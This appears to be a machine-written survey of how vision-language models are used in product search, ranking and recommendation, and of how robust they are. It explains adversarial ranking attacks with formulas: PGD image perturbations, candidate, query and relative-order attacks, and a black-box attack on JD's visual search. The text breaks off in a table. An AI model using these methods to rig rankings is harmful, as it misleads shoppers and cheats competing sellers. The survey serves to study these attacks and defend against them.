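# Robustness of Vision-Language Models in Search, Ranking and Recommendation

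## How vision-language models search, rank and recommend

A vision-language model (VLM) is a neural network that takes images and text as input and represents or reasons about them together. Search engines, online shops and recommender systems use VLMs to choose which products, web pages and pictures to show a person, and in what order. Shoppers mostly buy from the top of a list, so a product's rank affects how much its seller earns. The ranking can be wrong because the model handles a blurred photo or an unfamiliar product badly, or because a seller has altered a listing to make it rank higher.

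Suppose someone photographs a shoe on a train and types "What brand is this sneaker?" The shop has already done most of the processing by running every product image and description through a model and storing the results in an index. The system converts the photo and question into the same form and retrieves a shortlist of perhaps 50 or 100 products from the index, which a slower model then reorders.

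### Embeddings and the shortlist

The index holds embeddings. An embedding is the list of numbers that a model assigns to an image or a text, so that related items lie close together. The usual measure of closeness is cosine similarity, the cosine of the angle between two such lists:

$$\mathrm{sim}(q,d)=\frac{q\cdot d}{\|q\|\,\|d\|}$$

If each embedding had only two numbers, a query at (0.6, 0.8) would have a similarity of 0.96 to a trainer at (0.8, 0.6) and 0 to a teapot at (0.8, −0.6). Real embeddings are much longer. *Qwen3-VL-Embedding and Qwen3-VL-Reranker* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes two sizes of Qwen3-VL-Embedding, which produce 2,048 and 4,096 numbers per item.

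Developers get related items to lie close together by contrastive training. They show the model a query, one correct item $d^+$ and many wrong ones, and adjust the network to raise the share

$$p(d^+\mid q)=\frac{\exp(\mathrm{sim}(q,d^+)/\tau)}{\sum_{d}\exp(\mathrm{sim}(q,d)/\tau)}$$

where the sum runs over the correct item and the wrong ones. The temperature $\tau$ sets how much small differences count. Ma, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *Unifying Multimodal Retrieval via Document Screenshot Embedding*, set it to 0.02, at which a similarity lead of 0.1 makes the correct item about 150 times as probable as its rival.

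The older design is the dual encoder, of which OpenAI's CLIP is the best-known example. It uses one network for images and another for text, and both map their inputs into the same vector space. A photo with a question therefore yields two vectors, and the system's designers have to decide how to combine them. *SnapBench* (Chen, Ye and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of phone photos with short questions, averages two scores, $\tfrac12(s_{\text{img}}+s_{\text{text}})$, where $s_{\text{img}}$ compares the user's photo with the product photo and $s_{\text{text}}$ compares the question with the product caption. The weights are the same for every query, so the text score counts for half even when the question, such as "What brand is this sneaker?", fits the caption of almost any sneaker.

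VLM embedding models avoid this step. Their developers start with a model that can already answer questions about pictures and give it the photo and the question together, followed by an end marker. The model's internal vector at that marker becomes the embedding. The question and the image can affect each other before the model combines them into a single vector, though it may not weigh them sensibly.

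Which design works better depends on the task. *MIEB* (2025), which tested 50 embedding models on 130 tasks, found that VLM-based models did better than CLIP-style models on text inside images and multilingual material, but worse on fine distinctions such as bird species and dog breeds. A VLM-based model would therefore be better at reading the shoe's logo but worse at telling two similar shoes apart. Newer models have probably narrowed the gap on fine distinctions. On SnapBench's clean photos, where the wrong answers come from the same category as the right one, VLM embedding models beat dual encoders by 13 points on average, though the best dual encoder, SigLIP-SO400M, still outscored eight of the twelve VLM models.

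### One vector per page, or a thousand

Document search applies the same method to images of pages. Traditional systems extract the words with optical character recognition, detect the layout and cut the text into chunks, losing information at each step. DSE, a system by Ma and colleagues, works directly from a screenshot. It cuts the screenshot into a four-by-four grid, encodes each piece along with the whole page, and passes 2,448 patch vectors to a language model, which outputs a single vector. In a test on 1.3 million Wikipedia screenshots, DSE ranked a page containing the answer first for 46.2% of questions, against 29.5% for BM25, a standard keyword-matching formula. A text retriever built from the same base model reached 50.6%, so on text-heavy pages the main advantage of screenshots is convenience. On slides, retrieval from screenshots was clearly more accurate.

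*ColPali* (2024) kept many vectors per page. Each token of the query (roughly, each word or piece of one) gets a vector, each patch of the page gets a vector, and the score is

$$\mathrm{LI}(q,d)=\sum_{i}\max_{j}\,\langle q_i,d_j\rangle$$

The model finds the page patch that best matches each query token, then adds up the scores of those matches. This is called late interaction because the model compares the query and page only after encoding each separately. A small table in one corner can therefore match part of a query even if it would not dominate a summary of the whole page.

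The drawback of late interaction is that it needs much more storage. Version 1.3 of ColPali, the test bed in *Generative Late-Interaction Embeddings For Visual Document Retrieval* (2026), keeps 1,031 vectors of 128 numbers for each page, which takes about 264 GB for a million pages at two bytes per number. Wider vectors need far more space. *Nemotron ColEmbed V2* (2026) puts storage for a million page images at 3.8 GB with a single-vector model and 8,789 GB with a late-interaction one.

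Developers use multi-vector models despite the extra storage because the search quality is better. *Unlocking Multimodal Document Intelligence* (2026), a survey, plotted the top twenty models on a public page-retrieval leaderboard as of 25 August 2026, and the multi-vector models led at every model size. IBM's *Granite Embedding Vision R2* (2026) describes a compromise, a model that produces both single-vector and multi-vector embeddings in one pass. The single vector picks a shortlist and the multiple vectors reorder it. This adds about 1.5 milliseconds per query and comes within 0.001 of the quality score of a full multi-vector search. The operator can store the multiple vectors, which takes roughly 100 times the space, or recompute them for the shortlist alone.

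### Reranking

The methods described so far encode the product before the query is known. A reranker processes the product and query together, which allows a much closer comparison but requires a full run of the model for each candidate. That is too much computation to repeat for a million products per search, so shops rerank only a shortlist.

Qwen3-VL-Reranker works pointwise, one candidate at a time. Its prompt contains an instruction, the query and one document, and asks whether the document meets the requirements, with "yes" and "no" as the only permitted answers. The system never needs the answer written out. It reads off the model's raw scores (logits) for the two words and computes

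$$s=\mathrm{sigmoid}(\ell_{\text{yes}}-\ell_{\text{no}})=\frac{p(\text{yes})}{p(\text{yes})+p(\text{no})}$$

Logits of 3 for "yes" and 1 for "no" give a score of 0.88. The system sorts the shortlist by this score. Li, Zhang and colleagues also used the reranker's scores as training targets for the embedding model, so the two stages share some tendencies and possibly some weaknesses.

Li, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *MIPR*, tested this pipeline on 3,522 photo-and-question queries drawn from the search logs of Taobao, the Chinese shopping site. One query pairs a photo of a rusty kitchen knife with a question about restoring it. For each query, the embedding model chose 50 candidates from 30,731 products and the reranker sorted them. Reranking raised the share of queries with one of the best products in first place from 47.0% to 59.3%. But the shortlists contained only 79.6% of the best products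 on average, and no reranker can recover a product that the first stage has dropped. Anyone trying to cheat must likewise get a listing into the shortlist and then raise its rank, and a trick that works on one stage may not work on the other.

In listwise reranking, the model receives all the candidates at once. *Multimodal Generative Engine Optimization* (Du, Yu and colleagues, 2026) gives a complete example. The prompt describes the model's role as a recommender, shows ten product images in order, lists the ten names with brands, prices and descriptions, and ends with a request for a high-quality mop and a ranking from most to least recommended. The model, Qwen2.5-VL-7B, writes a numbered list with reasons. Before any attack, it ranked an O-Cedar mop first for removing over 99% of bacteria with just water, a claim taken from the seller's description.

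In listwise ranking, a model reads all the sellers' listings in one prompt and orders them without scoring each product separately, so a product's position depends on the competing listings. *E-GEO* (2025), a test bed for sellers' rewrites of product descriptions, has language models rank ten listings at a time in this way and name any that look misleading or manipulative.

### Recommendation

Models can also rank items by criteria other than relevance. The ranking model in Alibaba's *Pailitao-MMSearch* (2026) takes a shopper's photo and a set of candidate products and orders the products by the predicted probability of a click. If it used the shopper's past behaviour instead of the photo, it would be a recommender.

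A multimodal recommender predicts what a user wants from past behaviour together with item images and text. Designs differ, but a common one builds a vector for each item $i$ out of three parts:

$$e_i=v_i+W_{\text{img}}\,a_i+W_{\text{txt}}\,b_i$$

Here $a_i$ and $b_i$ are the image and text embeddings, usually from a pretrained encoder, and the matrices $W$ convert them to a common length. The system learns a separate vector $v_i$ for each item from clicks and purchases. A second network turns the items in a user's history into a user vector $u$, often giving recent items more weight. For example, someone who has just bought running shoes and a water bottle gets a user vector near the vectors of other running gear. The score of a new item $j$ is the dot product $u\cdot e_j$, and the user sees the $K$ items with the highest scores.

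Other systems leave out $v_i$, or give a VLM the history as text and pictures and have it choose the next item. Images are most clearly useful for new products. Nobody has clicked on these yet, so $v_i$ contains no useful information and the system relies almost entirely on the photo and description. A seller who can shift $a_i$ by editing a photo therefore has the most influence over how the system treats new products, for which it has the least evidence from buyers.

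### Recall@k

Recall@k is the share of the correct items that appear in the first $k$ results. If the index holds four listings for the shoe in the photo and the top ten results include three of them, Recall@10 is 3/4, or 75%. If the first result is one of the four, Recall@1 is 25%, and it cannot be higher because one position holds only one item.

Papers also use "recall" more loosely, to mean the share of queries with at least one correct item in the top $k$. This is more clearly called hit rate, and the difference is large. *MIPR* reports a recall at ten of 54.0% and a hit rate at ten of 85.6% for the same model on the same queries. SnapBench has an average of 4.77 correct items per query and reports Recall@1 as high as 79.1%, which would be very hard to reach under the strict definition, so its figures are best read as hit rates.

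### Corruption, shift and manipulation

Three kinds of problem lower these numbers. The first is corruption, or non-malicious damage to an input. Chen and colleagues simulate four kinds of damage to photos: additions such as watermarks and scribbles, removals such as cropping, quality loss such as blur and bad lighting, and geometric changes such as rotation. They corrupt the questions by adding typos from neighbouring keys, repeating or swapping words, and replacing the whole question with "What is this?"

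Distribution shift is a difference between the data a model was trained on and the data it meets in use. It can occur even when nothing is wrong with the input. ColPali, for example, was trained only on English pages but tested on French ones as well. Similarly, a perfect photo of a sneaker released last week is a shift for any model whose training ended last year.

Deliberate manipulation differs from both because the manipulator chooses changes for their effect on the ranking, whereas blur occurs independently of the model. The manipulator can try many changes and keep those that move the ranking, or calculate one that will. Good results on blurred photos are therefore weak evidence of safety against an attacker, because they measure performance under typical damage rather than the worst case an attacker looks for.

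### What an attacker controls and knows

| What changes | Who normally controls it | What manipulation consists of |
|---|---|---|
| One listing | Its seller | Editing the photo or description while all other listings stay fixed |
| The index | The search operator, and anyone allowed to upload | Corpus poisoning: adding manipulated items, with the model unchanged |
| The training data | The model's developer, and whoever wrote the pages or made the clicks that went into it | Training-data poisoning: adding manipulated examples before training |
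| The query | The user | Usually nothing: the attacker has to guess what users will ask |

Zhuang, Khramtsova and colleagues (2025) point out in *Document Screenshot Retrievers are Vulnerable to Pixel Poisoning Attacks* that in most of AI, poisoning a corpus means tampering with training data, but in search it usually means tampering with the collection being searched. In an open marketplace, uploading a listing adds an item to the index, so the first two rows of the table can describe the same act. A seller attacking the system must keep the photo attractive and the description readable to make a sale, but a vandal who only wants to spoil the results can inject garbage.

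Attackers are at a disadvantage when they can't control the query, and experiments vary in how large they make that disadvantage. Zhuang and colleagues test attacks on three kinds of queries: a small group that the attacker knows in advance, unseen queries of a familiar type, and unseen queries from another domain. An attack that works only on the known queries is still useful to a seller who cares mainly about one query, such as "best budget smartphone".

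Attackers also differ in what they know. A white-box attacker knows the whole model, including its weights. A grey-box attacker knows part of it, for example that a shop built its search on a public image encoder, but has no access to the layers the shop added. A black-box attacker sees only the outputs. *CORE Explained*, a walkthrough of one method for changing the rankings of AI search engines, assumes a black-box attacker. E-GEO also treats the engines as black boxes, but its experiments approximate them by giving a ranking prompt directly to models such as GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, which any seller could also do.

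An attack transfers if it is built on one model and works on a different one. Shops rarely publish their rankers, so much of the practical concern depends on transfer. Du and colleagues assume white-box access and argue that a real seller would practise on similar open models. This is plausible, but they test their attacks only on the model they optimised against, so their experiments do not measure whether the attacks would transfer.

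### How an attacker computes a change to an image

An adversarial perturbation is a change to an input computed to alter a model's output, usually kept small. For images the standard method uses the gradient. A digital photo is a long list of brightness values, three for each pixel (red, green and blue). The gradient gives, for every one of those values, the direction and the rate at which a small change would raise the quantity the attacker cares about, such as the similarity between the product photo and a likely query. The attacker moves every value a little in the helpful direction, recomputes the gradient, and repeats:

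$$x_{t+1}=\Pi_{\varepsilon}\big(x_t+\alpha\,\mathrm{sign}(\nabla_x S(x_t))\big)$$

Here $x_t$ is the image after $t$ steps, $S$ is the quantity to raise and $\alpha$ is the step size. The sign function keeps only the direction, so every value changes by the same amount. The projection $\Pi_{\varepsilon}$ then enforces the perturbation budget $\varepsilon$, which is the largest change the attacker may make to any value. It moves any value that differs from the original photo by more than $\varepsilon$ back to that limit, and any value outside the valid range back into it. This update is called the projected gradient step, and the whole method is called projected gradient descent (PGD).

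A common budget is 8/255. Pixel brightness runs from 0 to 255, so no value may change by more than 8 levels, about 3% of the range. A mid-grey of 128 may end up between 120 and 136, and pure white may darken to 247. Most people would notice nothing on a textured surface such as suede, but a careful viewer might see faint grain on the plain white background of a typical product shot.

Such small changes can matter because there are many of them and they all shift the similarity in the same direction. An image of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 brightness values. Suppose that changing one of them by one level changes the similarity by a ten-millionth. Changing all of them by 8 levels, each in the direction that helps, adds about 0.12, which would move a product above many others with similar scores. Random noise of the same strength mostly cancels out, typically shifting the similarity by about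 0.0003. Real models are less linear than this, which is why the attacker takes many small steps, but the comparison roughly explains why a model can tolerate grain from a cheap camera and still fail against calculated noise.

Some experiments don't set a budget of this kind. Zhuang and colleagues keep pixel values within the valid range and limit the changes by altering only the most influential pixels at each step or only a margin around the page. Du and colleagues penalise large and abrupt changes without forbidding them, and some of their altered photos have obvious blemishes.

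This gradient-based method is harder to apply to text, because a word can't be changed by a small amount. The model looks up each token in a fixed vocabulary, and the gradient does not pass through that lookup to the text. Du and colleagues work around this by optimising the added text as continuous numbers, then converting those numbers into words.

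## What companies report about systems in use

Company papers from 2025 and 2026 describe using VLMs at every stage of search and recommendation, from choosing a shortlist to producing the final list of products. In most of these systems, the VLM supplies embeddings or product attributes to another ranker, which sets the order by weighing them against clicks, prices and other signals. The effect of a manipulated photo should therefore depend heavily on where the system uses the VLM.

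### Features and candidates for another ranker

JD.com, one of China's largest online shops, uses a VLM only to supply features to a separate ranking model. Chen, Sheng and colleagues (2026), in *MMRM*, fine-tuned Qwen3-VL-4B, a small public VLM, on searches, clicks, additions to the cart and orders. The VLM reads a product's image, title and attributes such as price and shop name, and outputs four embeddings, one for each kind of behaviour. The ranking model uses these embeddings to find the relevant part of a shopper's history, then predicts the chances of a click, an addition to the cart and a purchase. For a running shoe, it would mainly use the sportswear in that history.

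The product photo may matter little in this system. To save time, Chen and colleagues at JD.com left images out when they compared batch sizes (the number of examples per training step). At the main model's batch size, the version without images scored 0.2007 at matching queries to clicked products, and the full model scored 0.2055. Most of the useful information seems to come from the text, though a manipulated image could still strongly affect a model trained with images.

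Xiaohongshu, a Chinese app for sharing posts, had a more extreme version of this problem. In *NoteLLM-2*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) built a recommender that finds posts similar to the ones a user has read and passes them to later ranking stages. They joined a language model to an image encoder and trained the pair on posts that the same people had read. The resulting model made almost no use of images. One version placed the right post in its top 100 for 71.5% of test pairs when given only the text, but for only 0.6% when given only the image. The team then had the model summarise the image separately from the text, and added the encoder's image features back in at the end. For short query posts with both text and image as input, these changes raised the share from 44.8% to 54.9%. They presumably also gave manipulated photos more influence, though the experiments do not measure that.

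Pinterest uses one embedding both to find candidates and to rank them. *PinCLIP* (Beal, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes a model trained on images with their text and on pairs of images that users had saved to the same board. The ranking models for the home feed, related images, search and advertising take the model's embedding as a feature. Search and related images also use it to find candidates.

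Walmart's visual search similarly separates retrieval from ranking. *Graded-Relevance Composed Multimodal Retrieval for E-commerce Visual Search at Scale* (Gupta, Mohapatra and colleagues, 2026) describes a VLM that retrieves candidates from hundreds of millions of items for a separate ranker. Kuaishou, a Chinese video platform with its own shops, uses *UniECS* (2025) to retrieve products for photo searches and find items in the same style, and reports 6.12% more orders.

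AliExpress uses a VLM to improve keyword search. The system, described in *SAM-D2Q* (Ma, 2026), reads a product's photo and title and adds likely search queries to the listing. A dress with flowers in its photo could then turn up for "floral dress" even if its title doesn't mention them. The company reports a 3.38% rise in gross merchandise value (GMV), the total value of goods sold.

### Setting the order

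*Smart Multi-Modal Search* (Arora, King and colleagues, 2024) describes an early case in which an image-text model had a large, direct effect on ranking. Adobe Express, a design tool, used CLIP to rerank its top 10,000 templates. Ranking by CLIP alone gave results that looked too similar and included too little recent and seasonal content. The team eventually gave CLIP about two thirds of the weight and the older ranker one third, and click-through rose by 7%.

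Taobao now has a more elaborate arrangement for shoppers who want exactly the product in their photo. Two bottles can look almost identical when one holds 200 mL and the other 250 mL, so visual similarity is not enough. REM, the system in Liu, Du and colleagues (2026), in *From Visual Similarity to Exact Match*, has a VLM read attributes from the shopper's photo. It chooses them from a list of values that the system collects from ten similar past searches. The system then compares these with each product's attributes and gives a matching value the weight

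$$W=\log\frac{|P|+1}{N_P+1}\times\log\frac{|C|+1}{N_C+1}$$

where $|P|$ is the number of products in the catalogue, $|C|$ is the number of candidates for this search, and $N_P$ and $N_C$ count how many of each have the value. Suppose that 1,000 products in a catalogue of a million are cashmere, including 2 of 50 candidates, while 200,000 have short sleeves, including 40 of the 50. A match on cashmere then counts about 56 times as much as a match on short sleeves.

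A fixed rule sorts the candidates. By default, it groups them into tiers by visual similarity, divides each tier into smaller tiers by attribute matches, and breaks the remaining ties by predicted clicks and purchases. For some kinds of search, it applies attribute matches before visual similarity. The rule therefore determines how much the VLM's evidence about what the shopper wants affects the ranking.

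PailitaoMMSearch2.0, another Taobao system, comes closest to letting a VLM decide everything. *PailitaoMMSearch2.0 Technical Report* (Ye, Gong and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that gives each product a three-part code, with 8,192 possible values for each part. The model takes a photo and a request, such as "sports shorts to match it", and writes product codes the way a language model writes words. It keeps several of the most probable codes and returns the matching products. Some applications show these products directly, while those with an established search pipeline mix them with their own results at the last step.

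### The online tests

The companies evaluated most of these systems with A/B tests, which send some traffic to the new system and the rest to the old one.

| Deployment | Report | Length and share of traffic | Gain over the old system |
|---|---|---|---|
| JD.com, product search | Chen and colleagues | One week | Click-through rate +0.42%, add-to-cart rate +0.37%, conversion rate +0.35% |
| Taobao, exact match | Liu and colleagues | Two weeks, 5% | Transactions +2.16%, GMV +4.11% |
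| Taobao, photo with a request | Ye and colleagues | About 14 days, about 10% | Transactions +27.04%, GMV +8.94% |
| Xiaohongshu, similar posts | Zhang and colleagues | One week, 10% | Clicks in a post's first thousand exposures +6.35% |
| Pinterest, ranking feature | Beal and colleagues | More than two weeks | Saves +0.91% (home feed), +1.84% (related images), +0.96% (search) |

These results are good evidence that the models help businesses at scale, but they are a poor basis for judging which design is best, because each company compared its new system with a different old one. JD.com already had a mature ranker, and its team considers even a 0.10% gain worth substantial revenue. Xiaohongshu's old system used the same language model with text only, so that test comes closest to isolating the value of images. The REM figures compare the new sorting rule with a weighted sum of scores, so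 they don't show what the VLM itself adds.

Taobao's 27% increase in transactions should also be read with caution, because GMV rose by only 9%, so the average transaction was worth about 14% less. An overall gain can occur alongside worse results for many searches. In an offline comparison, Taobao's own multi-stage pipeline returned more excellent results than the new 2B model for shoppers who wanted something similar to the pictured product (54.1% against 50.5%) or a modified version of it (50.1% against 40.6%). The new model did much better at finding matching items, such as shorts to go with a shirt (74.3% against 44.2%).

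PinCLIP's gains were much larger for new content. Saves of images less than 28 days old rose by 14.15% among related images and by 15.35% in search. This supports the expectation that images, and therefore altered images, matter most for new items.

VLMs can also influence rankings by evaluating them. *Advancing Relevance Measurement with Vision-Language Models for Web-Scale Search* (2026) describes how Pinterest uses fine-tuned VLMs to grade the relevance of search results in A/B tests. If these models consistently misgrade some kinds of results, the company could adopt a worse ranking, even if the ranking system uses no VLM.

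### Pinterest as a competitor for rank

Pinterest ranks content on its own platform and also practises generative engine optimisation, which means changing content so that other companies' AI-based search engines and assistants rank or cite it more highly. Zhang, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Generative Engine Optimization*, fine-tuned Qwen2-VL-7B to write queries that people might type when looking for something like a given image. For a picture that an ordinary caption would describe as a woman in a pink dress, a useful query is "garden party outfit ideas". The training data included queries for which Pinterest's images had already done well on outside search engines, as well as examples that GPT-4V wrote.

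Pinterest attaches the queries to its images, builds collection pages around them and links the two. An AI agent also looks for rising topics in sources such as Google Trends, so that Pinterest can publish pages before the demand appears in its own logs.

The company tested this for four weeks. Images with VLM-written queries and the matching links brought in 1.18 times as many user sessions as images under the existing system, and 9.2 times as much traffic from AI search. The 9.2-fold increase started from a small base if total sessions include those from AI search and other traffic didn't fall. In that case, an 18% overall rise means that AI search supplied at most about 2% of sessions under the existing system. The test changed the queries and the links together, so it can't separate their effects.

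Much of this work probably helps searchers. Three expert annotators rated the VLM's queries 4.47 out of 5 for relevance on average, against 3.28 for the existing system's. But Zhang and colleagues at Pinterest propose, as a next step, reinforcement learning on search-engine outcomes such as ranking position and AI citations. A model trained that way would learn whatever the engines reward, which may not be relevance. Their test also counts only Pinterest's gains, not the losses of other publishers that Pinterest displaces near the top of the results.

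### What the companies did not test

The papers on MMRM, REM, PailitaoMMSearch2.0, PinCLIP and NoteLLM-2 contain no tests with manipulated listings or with photos damaged in a controlled way, like those in SnapBench. They also do not compare online gains across seasons or countries.

Among these companies, Walmart comes closest to testing its system on poor images. Gupta and colleagues describe the difference between clean catalogue images and cluttered customer photos as a central problem. Their test set includes photos from customers' reviews, and they also use Street2Shop, a benchmark with 6,770 street photos of clothes. These photos test ordinary use realistically, but they don't measure how quickly results get worse as a photo becomes blurrier or darker.

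Liu and colleagues tested how well REM's product-side model picks out the important attributes and values of unfamiliar products. Its score fell only slightly, from 85.3 for popular products to 82.5 for products with no recorded behaviour. They leave incomplete or changing attribute lists to future work, and Ye and colleagues do the same for changes in the catalogue and traffic. Ye and colleagues also repair or remove misspelt and incomplete queries before training, so their training data is cleaner than what shoppers type. They don't report how this affects accuracy on messy queries.

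Adobe's older work comes closest to comparing markets. When Arora and colleagues added image embeddings to the first search stage, the share of searches with no results fell by 35% in English but by 14% in other languages.

A test of one or two weeks could not have settled these questions, partly because it is too short to cover a change of season. Sellers were no doubt gaming their listings throughout, but the old and new systems ranked the same listings, so the difference between their results doesn't measure how much damage the gaming did. Sellers also had little time to learn what the new system ranks highly, so a ranker that did well in its first two weeks could get worse as they adapt.

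### How the rest of the pipeline changes an attack

Researchers have attacked a commercial visual search service, but most attack experiments target a single model. The reranker in *UniRank* (Yang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) is typical of these models. The team, which includes Alibaba staff, tested it offline on scientific papers and design patents, where it beat earlier rerankers by 8.9% and 7.3% at putting a correct result first. In that setting, an image manipulated to raise its score would immediately move up the list. In an online shop, it would also have to get through several other steps. None of the company papers measures how those steps affect an attack, so what follows is inferred from the system designs they describe.

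Resizing and recompressing images should weaken many attacks. Walmart's model reads images at 224 by 224 pixels. Shrinking a 1,000 by 1,000 pixel photo to that size merges about 20 original pixels into each new one, which would average out much of the fine noise an attacker computed at full size. Recompression also discards fine detail. But an attacker who knows these steps can include them when computing the noise and look for changes that survive.

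Rounding has a less predictable effect. REM sorts products into two to eight tiers on each measure, so a small rise in similarity usually changes nothing, but one that crosses a boundary can lift a product past a whole group of competitors. Product codes may work in a similar way. The first version of *Pailitao-MMSearch* computed its codes by rounding a product's embedding in three successive steps. If a changed photo still rounded to the same code, it could have an effect only through the unrounded embedding, which that version also kept.

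Private training makes it harder for attackers to practise on a public model. PinCLIP found the right related image in its top ten for 57.2% of test queries, against 23.6% for the public Qwen3-VL-Embedding-8B, so the two evidently arrange images quite differently. JD.com is more exposed because its team trained every part of Qwen3-VL-4B except the vision encoder. Anyone can download that encoder, which is the first component to process JD.com's product photos, so a grey-box attack (one that uses partial knowledge of the system) is possible.

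Training on clicks could either correct or reinforce a manipulated ranking. A teapot that ranks highly for "running shoes" will get few clicks, so a ranker that learns from clicks should soon demote it. But a mediocre running shoe in the same position could attract many clicks, because people click on what they see first. PailitaoMMSearch2.0 feeds shoppers' interactions back into training after filtering out noise. If the filter accepts the clicks that a manipulated listing has gained, the next version of the model may learn to rank that listing highly.

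Seller reputation should limit what a new account can gain from an altered photo, at least where the ranker gives reputation much weight. It would do little to stop an established seller with good reviews from benefiting this way. The papers don't measure the effect of reputation separately.

REM partially checks for false product claims. A language model compares each attribute value with the seller's title, the product variants and other sources. REM treats the title as evidence rather than fact because titles can contain promotional text. But the model is instructed to remove a value only when the value conflicts with all the product evidence. A seller who wrote "cashmere" in every available field could probably pass this check, and would then benefit from the extra weight on rare values.

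Moderation gives platforms another chance to catch such claims. *WeMM-Ecom* (2026) tests a model for WeChat's shops on product moderation as well as retrieval. But *EVADE-Bench* (2025) describes merchants who already work around moderation by splitting words, using euphemisms, and cropping or distorting product images to hide forbidden claims. Existing models have significant trouble detecting this. Moderators would probably find it even harder to catch faint noise that raises a product's rank, since the photo still shows the right product and breaks no visible rule.

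## How an attack on a ranking is defined and measured

An image classifier labels each picture separately, so an attack on a picture works if the label changes. In a ranking, however, a product's place depends on its rivals' scores as well as its own. Zhou, Niu and colleagues (2020) gave this as their reason, in *Adversarial Ranking Attack and Defense*, for not simply reusing attacks developed for classifiers.

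Suppose a shopper searches with a photo of a shoe, and four listings have cosine similarities of 0.82 (A), 0.79 (B), 0.78 (C) and 0.71 (D). The seller of D alters the product photo. Raising D's score by 0.06 leaves it in last place at 0.77, while raising it by 0.09 moves it into second place at 0.80. To come first, D needs a rise of more than 0.11, which means turning its embedding about 10 degrees towards the query. The rough estimate given earlier for a budget of 8/255 was a rise of 0.12, which would be just enough to put D first.

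Now a fifth seller lists a closer match, E, with a similarity of 0.86. D needs a rise of more than 0.15 to come first, and the same rise of 0.12 only gets it to second place. D's photo, the query and the model have not changed. An attack's success rate therefore depends partly on the collection, and a rate measured on a small test collection may overstate how often the attack would succeed in a shop that sells fifty nearly identical shoes.

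### Attacks on a candidate or a query

An attacker would like to minimise the item's rank directly, but rank is a whole number. It stays the same under most tiny changes to the photo and then jumps, so its gradient gives the attacker no direction to follow. Zhou and colleagues replaced the rank with a set of inequalities. In the candidate attack, the attacker alters a candidate $c$ into $\tilde c$ so that, for every target query $q$ and every rival $x$,

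$$s(q,\tilde c)>s(q,x)$$

where $s$ is the similarity. (The original uses distances, which reverses the signs.) The loss adds up the shortfalls:

$$L_{\text{CA+}}=\sum_{q\in Q}\sum_{x\in X}\big[s(q,x)-s(q,\tilde c)\big]_+$$

The brackets $[\cdot]_+$ turn negative values into zero, so a rival that is already behind adds nothing to the loss. In the example with four shoes, D's shortfalls are 0.11, 0.08 and 0.07, which add up to a loss of 0.26. After D's score rises by 0.09, only A is still ahead and the loss is 0.02.

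The attacker reduces this loss by projected gradient descent, within the perturbation budget. With a single query, this is the same as raising the photo's similarity to that query, because every remaining inequality pushes the photo in the same direction. The loss matters more with several queries, because it gives extra weight to those for which many rivals are still ahead and none to those for which the item already leads. Reversing the signs inside the brackets gives an attack that lowers an item's rank. A malicious seller would want to use this attack on a competitor's photo, which is normally much harder to access.

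The query attack leaves the listings alone and alters the shopper's photo into $\tilde q$, so that a chosen set of candidates $C$ rises:

$$L_{\text{QA+}}=\sum_{c\in C}\sum_{x\in X}\big[s(\tilde q,x)-s(\tilde q,c)\big]_+$$

This attack requires someone who can intercept or supply the query image, such as a dishonest advertising company. Changing the query also changes every candidate's score at once, so an altered photo of a lamp might bring up shelves and toasters, which the shopper would notice. To counter this, a second term, weighted by a constant $\xi$, penalises the attack when the five most relevant other candidates lose their places.

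The two goals conflict. In a test on images of handwritten digits, an attack without the second term moved a chosen image from the middle of the list to the top 0.2%, but the images originally at the top fell to 33.6% of the way down. With a very large $\xi$, those images stayed within the top 0.1%, but the chosen image rose only to 37.9% of the way down.

### The tests of 2020

Zhou and colleagues tested their attacks on small image networks of the time, using handwritten digits, tiny greyscale pictures of clothes, and Stanford Online Products, a collection of 120,000 eBay photos. They reported each item's normalised rank, which is its rank divided by the length of the list. A randomly chosen item starts at about 50% on average.

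On the eBay photos, changing each pixel by at most 0.01 on a scale from 0 to 1, or about 2.5 brightness levels out of 255, moved a random product from 50% of the way down the ranking to 0.0% for one target query. The opposite attack moved products from the top 1.9% to 99.7%. Models trained on the harder datasets were easier to attack, and Zhou and colleagues guessed that commercial systems might be easier still.

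Normalised rank makes these attacks look more useful to a seller than they were. With ten target queries instead of one, the same budget moved the product to an average normalised rank of 2.6%. In a list of 60,000 products, that is around 1,560th place, where few shoppers would see it. Because of rounding, a product reported at 0.0% could be in 24th place.

Attacks also transferred poorly between networks. For handwritten digits, attacks built on one small network reached 2.1% on that network but only 31.3% on a larger one. *Adversarial Attack and Defense in Deep Ranking* (Zhou, Wang and colleagues, 2021) extended the work with better adversarial training for rankers and a robustness score that combines many kinds of attack, since a ranker's operator can't know which kind to expect.

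These experiments predate VLM-based search, so their success rates are weak evidence about current systems, but similar methods are still used. In 2025, Zhuang and colleagues attacked document retrievers by following the gradient to change an item's pixels and raise its similarity to a group of queries.

### The order attack and a commercial service

A seller in third place may care only about overtaking the two sellers above. Zhou, Wang and colleagues (2021), in *Practical Relative Order Attack in Deep Ranking*, defined an attack that rearranges a few chosen candidates and tries to leave them near the top of the list. The attacker picks an order $p_1,\dots,p_k$ and looks for a query image $\tilde q$ with

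$$s(\tilde q,c_{p_1})>s(\tilde q,c_{p_2})>\dots>s(\tilde q,c_{p_k})$$

This chain contains $k(k-1)/2$ pairs, and the loss again adds up the shortfalls:

$$L_{\text{ReO}}=\sum_{i<j}\big[s(\tilde q,c_{p_j})-s(\tilde q,c_{p_i})\big]_+$$

The full attack adds $\xi L_{\text{QA+}}$ to keep the chosen candidates near the top. Without that term, an attack on the eBay photos put five products in almost exactly the desired order, but their average rank fell to about 975th. Adding the term kept them near the top but left far fewer pairs in the right order.

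Some orders are impossible. If three embeddings lie on a straight line, no query can be closest to the first, next closest to the third and furthest from the one in the middle. Success is therefore a matter of degree, and the usual measure is Kendall's tau:

$$\tau=\frac{\text{pairs in the desired order}-\text{pairs in the opposite order}}{\text{all pairs}}$$

It runs from −1 to 1, and a random order scores 0 on average. For black-box attacks, Zhou and colleagues also counted a pair as wrong if either item had dropped out of the visible results.

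They then attacked JD SnapShop, JD.com's visual search service, which returned 50 products for each uploaded photo. The attack used only the order of the results. It repeatedly made small random changes to the query photo and used the results to estimate which direction of change brought the products closer to the chosen order. In the main example, changing each pixel by at most one brightness level out of 255 put the top five products into that order after 200 searches, which took under three minutes.

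| Product | Score before | Score after | Place among the five |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.7132 | 0.6960 | 1st, then 1st |
| B | 0.6336 | 0.5724 | 2nd, then 5th |
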